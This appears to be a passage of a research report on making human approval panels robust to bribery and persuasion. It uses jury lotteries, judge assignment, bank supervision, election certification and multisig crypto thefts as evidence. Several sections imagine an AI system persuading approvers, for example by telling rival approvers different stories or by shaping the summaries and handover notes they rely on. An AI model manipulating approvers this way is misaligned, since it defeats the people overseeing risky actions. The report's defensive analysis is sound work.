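The reread will also fail if the successor relies on the same AI assistant, which may have drafted the earlier reasons and may also write the handover notes. The Federal Reserve's conditions suggest replacing the assistant temporarily instead of the approver. For two weeks, the organisation would switch to a different system with no access to the first one's notes, conversations or instructions, and use it to brief approvers on the pending requests and a sample of old ones. If approvals of some kind of request fell sharply during those weeks, the organisation would have a reason to check what the first assistant had been telling people. The switch would not reveal errors that both systems share.

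## The record of random assignment in courts and inspections

Under rotation, somebody still decides who takes each post, and customs officials have bought and sold that decision. A lottery removes that decision, at least in principle. Courts have drawn jurors and judges by lot since antiquity, and people have found several ways to get around the draw.

### Jurors drawn on the morning of the trial

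In classical Athens, a jury could have more than 500 members. According to Conover (2014), in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, officials drew the jurors from a pool of 6,000 on the morning of the trial. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, describes ten entrances to the courts, one for each tribe, and a hundred chests for the jurors' tickets. He writes that the presiding magistrates also received their courts by lot, so that "no one may know which court he will have". Once the jurors had arrived, the magistrate drew the names of the people who would run the water clock and count the votes, so that no one could tamper with them beforehand.

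Suppose a defendant faces 501 jurors, and 45% of the pool would acquit him without a bribe. If he knew who was on the jury, he could win by bribing about 26 of the jurors who would otherwise convict him. Before the draw, he would have to bribe 300 people in the pool for an even chance. That is only 5% of the pool, whereas an attacker in the 60-person example has to sway half, because that example assumes everyone else will vote no. An attacker with a borderline request therefore needs far fewer people than the earlier figures suggest.

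Historians disagree about how well the system worked. *Life, Death, and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* states that random selection and large juries "precluded bribery or corruption". Conover points out that Athenians still worried about corrupt courts. In the mid-fourth century BC they re-enrolled every citizen because they feared that foreigners had got onto the registers through corrupt trials. Conover also cites evidence that political clubs made it possible to bribe juries, perhaps because a club could reach many jurors through its members.

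The most notorious briber was Anytus, a politician said to have bought his acquittal. His trial probably took place in the late fifth century BC, when jurors still seem to have served in the same court for long periods, so it isn't evidence against the later practice of assigning jurors to courts by lot each morning.

Conover considers it impossible to measure how effective the Athenian reforms were overall. In Conover's view, given in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Lessons from Athenians’ Efforts to Define Corruption* (2021), they did not reduce bribery rates, a judgment that covers politicians as well as jurors. Frequent accusations are also hard to interpret, since they could mean that bribery was common or that Athenians were quick to suspect it.

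### Ten rounds to elect a doge

From 1268 until 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating lotteries with votes. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) lists the ten rounds. The Great Council drew 30 members by lot, then drew nine from those. The nine elected 40 people, each of whom needed seven votes. A lottery cut the 40 to 12, who elected 25, and the process continued until a college of 41 elected the doge with at least 25 votes.

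Suppose one faction held 60% of the council and its rival 40%. The larger faction would get at least seven of the first nine electors in 23% of draws, and the smaller one in 3%. In the other 74%, neither could name anybody without votes from the other side. The high threshold was as important as the lottery, because under a simple majority rule the larger faction would have controlled this step 73% of the time.

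Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, conclude only that the procedure offered "some resistance to corruption of voters". Venice also sequestered the voters, so it is hard to credit the lotteries alone for that resistance. Molinari uses a mathematical model to argue that the rules may have contributed to the republic's stability by giving minorities a better chance. Corruption may also have been limited because the office was not worth a very large bribe. According to an introduction to a chronicle published by Fordham University, the doge had "much magnificence, but little real power".

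### Choosing a courthouse to choose a judge

Many courts assign judges to cases at random. Macfarlane (2024), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, explains that this prevents judges from choosing their cases and parties from choosing their judge. Most of the 94 US federal district courts, where federal cases begin, assign cases randomly, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference Issues Policy Regarding Random Assignment of Judges* (2024). But some assign each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it, and some divisions have only one judge.

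Where one judge hears all or nearly all of a courthouse's cases, a plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing the courthouse, a practice known as judge shopping. Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024), in *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”*, describe such courthouses across the United States. If one of a district's ten judges is sure to favour a plaintiff, a district-wide draw gives the plaintiff a 10% chance of getting that judge. Filing at a courthouse where that judge hears every case makes it certain. The plaintiff doesn't have to bribe or persuade anyone, because the judge already agrees.

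In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to limit judge shopping. Under the new policy, set out in a memo to the courts (Van Tatenhove, 2024, *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*), district courts should draw from all their judges when a civil case seeks to block or compel the enforcement of a law across a whole state or the whole country. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts require random judge assignments to avoid judge shopping* notes that courts could keep sending other cases to single-judge divisions.

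Critics objected that federal law makes each district's chief judge responsible for assigning cases. The committee replied that it was giving instructions on how to deter judge shopping, not issuing a mandate, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. A court that benefits from attracting certain plaintiffs can therefore decline to follow the policy. Other critics complained that the policy seemed to focus on political cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024).

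An organisation creates the same opening if it divides its 60 approvers among several offices and lets the requester choose where to apply. If one office has only five approvers, those five decide every request it receives, and an attacker needs to sway only three of them.

### A test of whether appeals panels are random

Federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, and legal scholars long assumed that the courts formed these panels at random. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) tested this assumption on more than 10,000 panels from 12 courts over five years. For each court, they used a computer to draw the same number of panels at random 100,000 times, taking into account how often each judge had served. They then compared how many Republican appointees sat on the real and simulated panels.

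In four courts, the differences were large enough that chance would produce them less than 10% of the time. The biggest differences were in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. It had 505 panels with no Republican appointee, compared with an average of 442 in the simulations. If all 12 courts drew their panels at random, four or more would fail this test less than 3% of the time.

But the result depends on what counts as a draw. Some courts draw three judges and have them sit together for several days, and the main test counted each day as a separate draw. This can make an ordinary fluctuation look significant, as counting one coin toss three times would. When Chilton and Levy removed repeats within a week, only two courts still had significant results, and chance would produce at least two such results about a third of the time. They prefer the original count because a court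 can also introduce bias when it decides which panels sit longer, but the statistics alone are not conclusive.

Interviews are more informative. Levy interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five of the courts and called strictly random selection "a myth" (quoted in SoCal Appellate, *Are panels really random?*, 2017). Schedulers have to work around holidays, conflicts of interest and the preferences of semi-retired judges, and they try not to give anyone several weeks of hearings in a row. Chilton and Levy do not suggest improper motives, and Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have valid reasons to depart from randomness.

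An attacker can also exploit those reasons. If six of the 60 approvers are swayed and the person running the draw lists 30 of the others as unavailable, the risk of a compromised panel rises from 0.54% to 4.1%, even though the draw from the remaining 30 is fair.

A scheduler can also steer panels out of conviction. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* describes how Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit in the 1960s, arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel so that the courts would carry out the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings. Many people today would approve of his aim, but a scheduler misled by a persuader could steer panels with an equally clear conscience.

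### Tampering with the software that picks judges

Several countries have replaced the official who assigned cases with software. Until 2010, the heads of Ukrainian courts chose which judge would hear a case. Slidstvo.Info's *Kharkiv judge on order* reports that people could pay for the "right" judge under that system, and that the demand continued after an automated draw replaced it. *Ukrainian anti-corruption journalists expose manipulation behind Kolomoisky & other notorious court rulings* (Coynash, 2019) describes a journalistic investigation that uncovered ways of bypassing the draw at an important court in Kyiv.

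In North Macedonia, prosecutors accused a former president of the Skopje criminal court of bypassing the case-assignment software and giving at least 40 cases to judges he preferred between 2013 and 2016. Meta.mk reported that a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in February 2022 and ordered a retrial, according to MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022), so the accusation was then unproven.

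Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council investigated after concerns arose about the choice of a judge for a bank's insolvency case. The Sofia City Court had not sent the council the record of the initial selection and blamed its internet connection, but the council found no evidence of this, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. In April 2020 the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) announced an investigation after an audit found that a user of the country's central allocation system with access to one court could allocate cases in another. The system's logs also showed suspicious activity that appeared to be an attempt at manipulation.

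These cases show that a lottery makes whoever runs it the target. If one clerk or technician can set the result, an attacker needs to win over only that person, and perhaps a few approvers for them to select, instead of half the pool. The Athenians seem to have understood this, since they also drew lots for the officials who ran the courts.

### Public seeds, logs and audits

One remedy is a public seed that the organiser can't control. The organisation first fixes the text of the request and a numbered list of eligible approvers. It also publishes a formula to turn, say, next Saturday's national lottery numbers into five places on the list. After the lottery, anyone can repeat the calculation, so the organiser can't discard an unwelcome panel and draw again without someone noticing.

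A fully public draw also lets an attacker see whom to approach. Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another* reports that Bulgaria used such a draw, held in front of the media, to choose one of 22 judges to investigate its prosecutor general. An approval panel could keep its members secret by giving each approver a private number and leaving a sealed copy of the list of names and numbers with an auditor before the draw. The drawn numbers would be public, but the auditor would reveal the names only after the vote. This prevents the clerk from rigging the draw, but not from leaking the names.

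Logs help when the people who run the system can't edit them. They should include abandoned draws and every excluded approver, with the reason for the exclusion. If a record is missing, the organisation should repeat the draw, even if staff blame the internet connection. Publishing full details before the vote would reveal who is on the panel, so an outside auditor could hold them until afterwards. People who didn't build the software should also inspect it. Bulgarian judges asked for a replacement system designed openly by independent specialists, according to BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*.

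Statistical audits can reveal repeated manipulation. The investigative outlet Bivol found that the Sofia City Court had assigned the same lay juror to 24 of one judge's 27 cases, which would be almost impossible in a random draw. Bivol says a report by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed its evidence.

Subtler manipulation takes longer to detect. In a fair draw of five people from 60, each person serves on 8.3% of panels. Suppose a dishonest clerk puts a favourite on 20% of them. After 20 draws, the favourite has served about four times, but in a fair lottery about five of the 60 people would serve at least that often. After 100 draws, she has served about 20 times, and the chance that anyone would serve at least that often in a fair lottery is about 1%. An attacker who needs only one harmful approval can rig a single draw without leaving such a pattern, because any five names are as likely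 as any other five. For irreversible actions, preventing rigging therefore matters more than auditing past draws.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on random assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year from an auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the price of a typical audit was lower than the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

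The regulator already required a form of rotation, under which a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could also lose their certification. Neither rule prevented widespread cheating, probably in part because the plant also chose the next auditor. An auditor known for leniency could therefore find new clients to replace those it lost to rotation.

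Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

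Auditors had been hiding a lot of pollution. In the comparison group, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not just due to better auditors joining the programme.

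The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for some of the average effect, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

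Nobody knows how much of this success came from random assignment, because the experiment tested all four changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. Duflo and colleagues expect the effects of the changes to depend on each other. Without random assignment, plants could more easily make secret payments to auditors, and random assignment alone would not help an auditor whose fee was too low to pay for measurements.

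Under random assignment, a plant in Gujarat could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or reward a lenient one with repeat business, though it still knew who its auditor was and could have offered a bribe. An organisation that lets project teams choose their own reviewers gives those reviewers a similar incentive to be lenient, which it could remove by making the assignments itself. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, along with set fees and repeat checks, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*.

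### When persuasion doesn't go person by person

Drawing jurors on the morning of a trial hampers a briber who has to pay them one at a time, but it does nothing to stop a rumour that has already reached the whole pool. The same is true of Venice's lotteries, except that the city's high voting thresholds could still block a message that had persuaded only part of the council.

Preventing judge shopping still helps against mass persuasion because it stops an attacker from choosing approvers the message has already convinced. If the message has convinced 18 of the 60 approvers, an attacker who can choose the panel is certain to succeed, while a random draw reduces the chance of success to 15%. If the message has convinced 36, a random draw reduces the chance only to 69%.

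In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment weakened deals between individual plants and auditors, but these measures would do little about an auditor who sincerely believed a false account of the plant's emissions. Repeat measurements by a second team could still expose the mistake, because that team took its own samples instead of listening to the same account. An organisation could likewise have a second team check the facts that a request relies on, such as whether a safety valve works. The second team in Gujarat typically arrived ten days after the auditor. For an irreversible action, approvers would need the second team's results before they voted.

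## Field evidence on approvers from separate institutions and rival parties

A second team is a useful check only if it would not fall for whatever misled the first. Approvers can differ in what they know, whom they answer to and what they want, and each difference protects against a different influence.

Suppose a chemical company wants approval to restart a plant after a leak. An engineer from another firm may have seen a similar fault before, which makes her harder to fool with a misleading technical report. A government inspector may know less than the engineer, but the company's managers can't dismiss him, so he can resist their pressure. A representative elected by the plant's neighbours has little to gain from a restart, so an argument about lost profits is unlikely to persuade her. But the inspector and the representative might both believe the misleading report, and the engineer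 might want the plant open because her firm supplies it.

### State and federal bank supervisors

A US bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency (the Federal Reserve or the FDIC). Since the mid-1990s they have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5.

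*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The fixed schedule makes this comparison more reliable than most, because a bank's turn with each supervisor doesn't depend on its finances. A bank's health may change between examinations, but there is no reason for it to get worse mainly before the federal ones. Such comparisons are usually misleading because banks can choose their regulators, and if weak banks seek out lenient supervisors, a difference in ratings may come from the banks. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter in 2007 and so escaped one regulator that had increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and another that disliked a type of mortgage it sold.

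Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as almost twice as often, but the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. Federal supervisors made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the ratings of banks' management, where examiners have the most discretion. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen at federal examinations and recover at state ones. The true gap may be larger, because some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts in the six months before a federal examination.

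Separate institutions can therefore judge the same case differently under identical rules. But one institution was systematically more lenient, and a persuader who knows which one can plan accordingly.

### Why the local supervisors were softer

State supervisors seem to have worried more than federal ones about the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the two was about 50% wider. Knowledge mattered too, since the gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners.

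Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired, states where examiners often moved to jobs in finance should have been more lenient, but they were stricter. A persuader wouldn't have to corrupt a supervisor who already cares about local jobs, and could instead argue that a refusal would lead to job losses.

The leniency probably did harm. When the gap between a bank's past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. This is only a correlation, though, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero.

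### Taking turns or deciding together

Before the rotation began, state-chartered banks had both supervisors at once. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision didn't change. After the supervisors began taking turns, the state-chartered banks got better ratings and held slightly less capital relative to their assets, probably because the stricter supervisor had prevailed when both were present and now supervised each bank only half the time.

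For an approval panel, this favours requiring consent from both institutions rather than letting them alternate. Suppose one institution would approve 40% of harmful requests and the other 20%. If they take turns and the attacker can choose when to apply, the risk is 40%. If both must consent, the risk falls to 8% when their mistakes are unrelated, and to 20% when the lenient institution would approve every harmful request that the strict one approves. State supervisors often reversed downgrades when their turn came, so the organisation should also stop the lenient institution from reversing refusals on its turn.

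### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Approvers from separate institutions don't always have independent knowledge. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of whether programs written separately fail independently. Engineers wanted to run several versions of a critical program at once and take a majority vote, hoping that one programmer's mistake would be outvoted.

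Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

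The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Having programs written in different states didn't help much either. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and the same Californian program failed on all of them.

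Four of the programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Nobody had misled them, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone go wrong in the same places. An attacker could exploit this by making a request depend on a point that most specialists misunderstand.

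Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that, on average, at least two of three randomly picked programs would have failed on the same test about 37 times in a million, compared with 702 failures for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the figure for three programs would have been about one. Separate teams can therefore be well worth having, even though they provide much less protection than they would if their failures were independent.

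The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was only one problem to solve. However, the student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the European systems that used several versions in practice had common faults. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that researchers still disagreed about how correlated such faults are. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because AI systems have made extra versions easy to write. The nine AI judges provided only about two independent votes, which is a reason for caution about relying on versions written by AI.

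Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which backup parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent this, rather than trusting chance to make the backups different. An organisation could do the same by choosing approvers who work by different methods, instead of assuming that people with different employers will think differently.

### Two parties at the ballot count

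Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Stopping a train is usually safe. An approval panel can likewise refuse whenever its members disagree, if a refusal does little harm. Elections are harder because refusing to approve a valid result is harmful.

US election offices pair people from rival parties at several stages. In Colorado, teams from both parties read randomly selected paper ballots and record the votes, which software compares with the machine count. A canvass board then checks the totals and formally approves, or certifies, the result. In El Paso County, the board consists of a representative of each major party and the county clerk, according to *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026).

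Many of the clerks who run US elections are elected as party candidates. Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2024), in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, collected the results of 5,880 elections for these posts from 1998 to 2018. They compared presidential results in counties where a Democrat narrowly won the race for clerk with results in counties where a Republican did. Counties with close races for clerk should be similar in other ways, whereas a strongly Democratic county tends to elect a Democratic clerk and to vote for a Democratic president regardless of who the clerk is.

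The clerk's party gained less than 0.4 percentage points. This doesn't rule out an effect small enough to matter only in a very close election, or a few officials who swing their own counties a lot. The study also can't show whether two-party teams work. Most states in the study require poll workers from both parties, which may restrain a partisan clerk, but Ferrer and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that clerks of both parties tend to agree on how to run elections and that their choices have modest effects on the result. They also cite research from Ukraine, where control of the committees that run elections raised a party's vote share by a few percentage points.

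### Officials who refused to certify

Since 2020, some local officials have refused to certify results, many of them influenced by the false claim that Donald Trump won that year's presidential election. Michigan Public's *What happens if local officials won't certify elections?* (2024) reports that, according to the watchdog group CREW, more than two dozen officials had refused in federal elections by late 2024, and most were still in office. Brennan Center researchers found that the refusals in the 2024 cycle had more to do with disputes over local races.

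These refusals are the closest thing in the election record to mass persuasion of approvers. A single claim reached officials across the country and swayed far more of them in one party than in the other. But those officials withheld approval rather than gave it, and others may have believed the claim but certified anyway because the law required it.

Courts have usually resolved the refusals by ordering officials to certify. In 2022, two Republicans on the three-member board of Cochise County, Arizona, let the certification deadline pass. They were not satisfied that the counting machines were properly certified, but they cited no problem with the results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Holdout Arizona county certifies election after judge’s order* (2022). Three days after the deadline, a judge gave the board until five o'clock that afternoon to certify. One of the Republicans then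 joined the Democrat in voting to certify, and the other stayed away. The delay had put more than 47,000 people's votes at risk, Michigan Public (2022) reported. In Waynesboro, Virginia, a judge also ordered two officials who wanted to count the ballots by hand to certify the results, according to ABC News' *Virginia judge orders election officials to certify results*.

Judges can do this because certification isn't discretionary. CREW (2024) traces that principle to state court rulings from around 1900. In Michigan, officials who wilfully fail to perform their election duties can face criminal penalties, according to a guide by Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit. Arizona's secretary of state tried to add a rule that would have let him complete the statewide result without a county that refused to certify. A federal judge rejected it, partly because the state had other ways to ensure all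 votes counted, Votebeat (2024) reported.

The November 2026 midterms went more smoothly. Boards with members of both parties certified the results in all 83 Michigan counties, as the Michigan Secretary of State (2026) announced in *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election*. In six Colorado counties, Republican representatives refused to sign, but the results stood because certification needs only a majority of each board. *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026) reports that multiple board members in the state had also refused in 2023 and 2024. *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (2026), by Voting Rights Lab, a group that campaigns for voting access, warns that many races had wide margins and that a closer election might have exposed weaknesses.

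### What an organisation can copy

Majority rule prevented deadlock in Colorado, but in Cochise County it let two members block the result. Majority rule also takes away a rival's veto, so if two members of a three-person panel believed a persuader, they could approve a dangerous action over the third member's objection.

The court orders are even harder to copy, because an approver is not a safeguard if somebody can order her to say yes. An organisation could, however, separate facts from judgement by requiring an approver who has seen the record of a safety test to confirm that the test took place, while leaving her free to vote against the request.

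That would also answer a fair complaint from David Brown, one of the Colorado Republicans who refused to sign. He said certification implied confidence in a system the board had no power to examine, though he claimed no evidence of wrongdoing. Approvers should know exactly what they are certifying and be able to check it.

### Rivals who find errors and rivals who always object

Rivals can make good approvers because they have a motive to look for mistakes that friendly colleagues might overlook. They may also react differently to the same message. Suppose a message has a 60% chance of swaying each member of one party and a 10% chance of swaying each member of the other. A persuader with a separate message for each party might have a 60% chance of swaying each member of both. The table gives the risk that a panel is compromised if members respond independently and a request needs three yes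 votes.

| Panel | One message that suits the first party | A separate message for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Four members of the first party | 48% | 48% |
| Two members of each party | 7% | 48% |
| Two members of each party and a neutral fifth | 21% | 68% |

(In the middle column, the neutral member has a 35% chance of being swayed.)

With two members from each party, neither party can approve anything alone, which cuts the risk from 48% to 7%. But if one party refuses everything, nothing passes. Adding a neutral fifth member lets requests pass without that party, but raises the risk. An attacker may also want deadlock. If the request is to shut down a dangerous machine, the attacker can keep it running by swaying only two of the four members.

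An objection from a rival who objects to everything is also useless as a warning. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. If a rival objects to 80% of harmful requests and 5% of good ones, an objection raises the chance that a request is harmful to 14%. If she objects to 90% of harmful requests and 60% of good ones, it raises the chance to only 1.5%. Boulder County's clerk called it "completely routine" for the Republican representative to refuse. An organisation could ask objectors to name a specific fault that somebody else can check, and record how often each objector is right.

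### Shared interests and separate stories

Rivals can also agree on a decision that harms other people. Two competing manufacturers on a safety panel would both save money if it approved a cheaper and weaker test, so neither has a reason to object, even if they haven't conspired. Competition in the market doesn't guarantee opposing interests on a particular request, so the organisation needs an approver who would be harmed by a bad decision, such as a representative of the customers.

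As the table shows, pairing rivals gives no protection if the persuader has an equally effective message for each side. An AI system might tell a union's nominee that a new machine will prevent injuries, and tell management's nominee that the machine will let the company cut staff. If the two sides exchange written reasons before the final vote, the union's nominee will read about the job cuts.

Exchanging reasons works less well when the persuader tells the two sides compatible stories. If the union hears that a machine is safer and the management hears that it is cheaper to run, comparing the claims will reveal no contradiction, even if both are false. A persuader may not need two stories, since packing in facts seems to persuade better than tailoring, and one detailed but misleading argument might sway both sides. Opposing interests help most when the persuader appeals to what people want,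 but the panel also needs someone who can check the facts.

### Approvers in different countries

An organisation could also seat approvers in different countries. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for European banks, where a shared supervisor sits above the national ones. National supervisors had seemed unwilling to act promptly during Europe's banking crisis, and the American results suggest one reason is that local supervisors worry about the local economy. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rules that would let more distant supervisors step in, especially in hard times and at larger banks.

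A foreign approver would likewise have less reason to protect local jobs, which makes her a better check on local interests. But she might also care less about local dangers, because a laboratory accident that would harm only people nearby poses no risk to someone 1,000 kilometres away.

Choosing approvers who use different languages and media would protect against some campaigns. An approver in Portugal is unlikely to see a Finnish newspaper, much as jurors from another city may have missed the coverage of a local crime. But an AI system can make the same argument in Portuguese and Finnish, and approvers in both countries may use the same assistant. Even without a common persuader, they may make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Virginia and California did.

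Separate legal systems offer a protection that translation can't remove, because a government that can prosecute or dismiss an approver at home has less power over one abroad. This protection helps only if the request needs consent in both countries. If consent in either is enough, the attacker can apply where the approvers are easier to persuade or the law is weaker, just as banks choose among regulators.

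Secrecy rules or export controls may also prevent a foreign approver from reading the full request, so she has to rely on someone else's summary.

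## Incident records on shared screens and emergency overrides

When approvers rely on someone else's summary, what happens after the vote may differ from what the summary described. Even a panel of honest, independent and well-chosen people can therefore approve something that none of them has seen.

### The transfer that Bybit's signers saw

One of the largest wallets at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, released funds only after several authorised people had signed. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

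According to MSMT, a group of governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, the signers handed control of the wallet to the thieves when they approved what they thought was a routine internal transfer. All of them viewed the request through software from another company, Safe, and the thieves had altered what that software displayed. Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Safe confirmed the findings, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

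The thieves who stole from Bybit didn't have to bribe or persuade any of the signers. Choosing signers by lot or rotating them would have made no difference, because the replacements would have looked at the same screen. Seniority didn't help either. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* notes that the last person to sign was Bybit's chief executive. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says the altered display affected only Bybit's wallets, so other customers couldn't have raised the alarm.

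The signers could also view the request on the small hardware devices that hold their signing keys. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they signed without verifying the full details there. But Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) says that such devices don't display the full meaning of what the user is signing. If so, telling the signers to be more careful would have achieved little, because a second screen is a check only if the approver can understand what it shows.

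### Four signatures from two companies

Thieves took about $230 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange, in July 2024, even though each request needed three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal, a separate company that supplied the wallet service. MSMT reports that an investigation found no evidence that anyone had broken into the three devices WazirX's staff used to sign. Outside researchers suspect that someone altered the requests, so that the staff approved a change to the wallet's rules when they meant to approve a transfer. That explanation is speculative, and Liminal has disputed WazirX's accusations.

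The remedy is for approvers to check the request through different tools. Suppose a request needs three of five votes, the approvers would refuse it if they saw what it really was, and an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting any one display. If three or more approvers share a display, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. If each approver has a display that the attacker must corrupt separately, the risk falls to about one in 100,000.

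Five separate tools would be a lot to maintain. With two, the risk is one in 10,000, provided that the organisation stops any request that the tools describe differently. Without that rule, four approvers looking at the false display could outvote the one looking at the true display. The tools also need separate data sources, because even programs from different makers amount to a single display if they fetch the description from the same server.

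An AI assistant that summarises requests for the whole panel is also a shared display, so at least one approver should read the original request. Whoever carries out the action should get the approved text from the panel, not the requester, and check that the action matches it. Otherwise an attacker could swap the request after the vote.

### Thefts without a denominator

MSMT links at least $2 billion in thefts from Bybit, WazirX and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin to attacks on companies that supplied their wallet services. The Bybit case proves that one false display can defeat several approvers at once, and the investigation shows how. But we can't estimate from such cases how often this happens. MSMT counts only thefts that it can confidently attribute to North Korea, and it doesn't count the attacks that approvers stopped or the requests they handled without trouble. Three thefts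 among 1,000 wallets would suggest a much more serious weakness than three among a million.

Some of the accounts also come from companies with a reputation to protect. Bybit described itself as "100% secure" in its announcement six days after the largest reported theft of its kind. Bybit's claim about where the break-in happened is more credible because Safe accepted it and the later government report matches it.

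### Why hospitals let staff override the rules

Hospitals build emergency overrides into their access controls. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to check immediately for allergies, and the patient can't give permission to open the record. *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?*, advice from the Australian doctors' insurer Avant, gives a similar case as an example of a proper override. It adds that doctors usually have to decide quickly and can find the rules confusing.

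*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis by Lillian Røstad, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules to cover every case. When there is doubt, most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals, refuse access by default, while hospital systems allow it. Operators of dangerous machinery also need to be able to act without waiting for approval. If a pipe bursts, someone has to close the valve before five approvers could read a request.

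Hospitals try to compensate by checking afterwards. The system logs who opened which record and prompts them for a reason, and somebody is supposed to review the log.

### Exceptions for half the records

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined such a log from a Norwegian hospital record system. They concluded that too many staff used exceptions, and too often, for the word "exception" to fit. Nobody could feasibly have checked the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a ready-made list.

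Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports figures from Røstad's doctoral work on eight hospitals in central Norway. The hospitals had a general exception for legitimate needs that the access rules had failed to anticipate, and a stricter one only for emergencies. In one month, the general exception accounted for 17% of all the times staff opened a record, and the stricter one for 0.07%.

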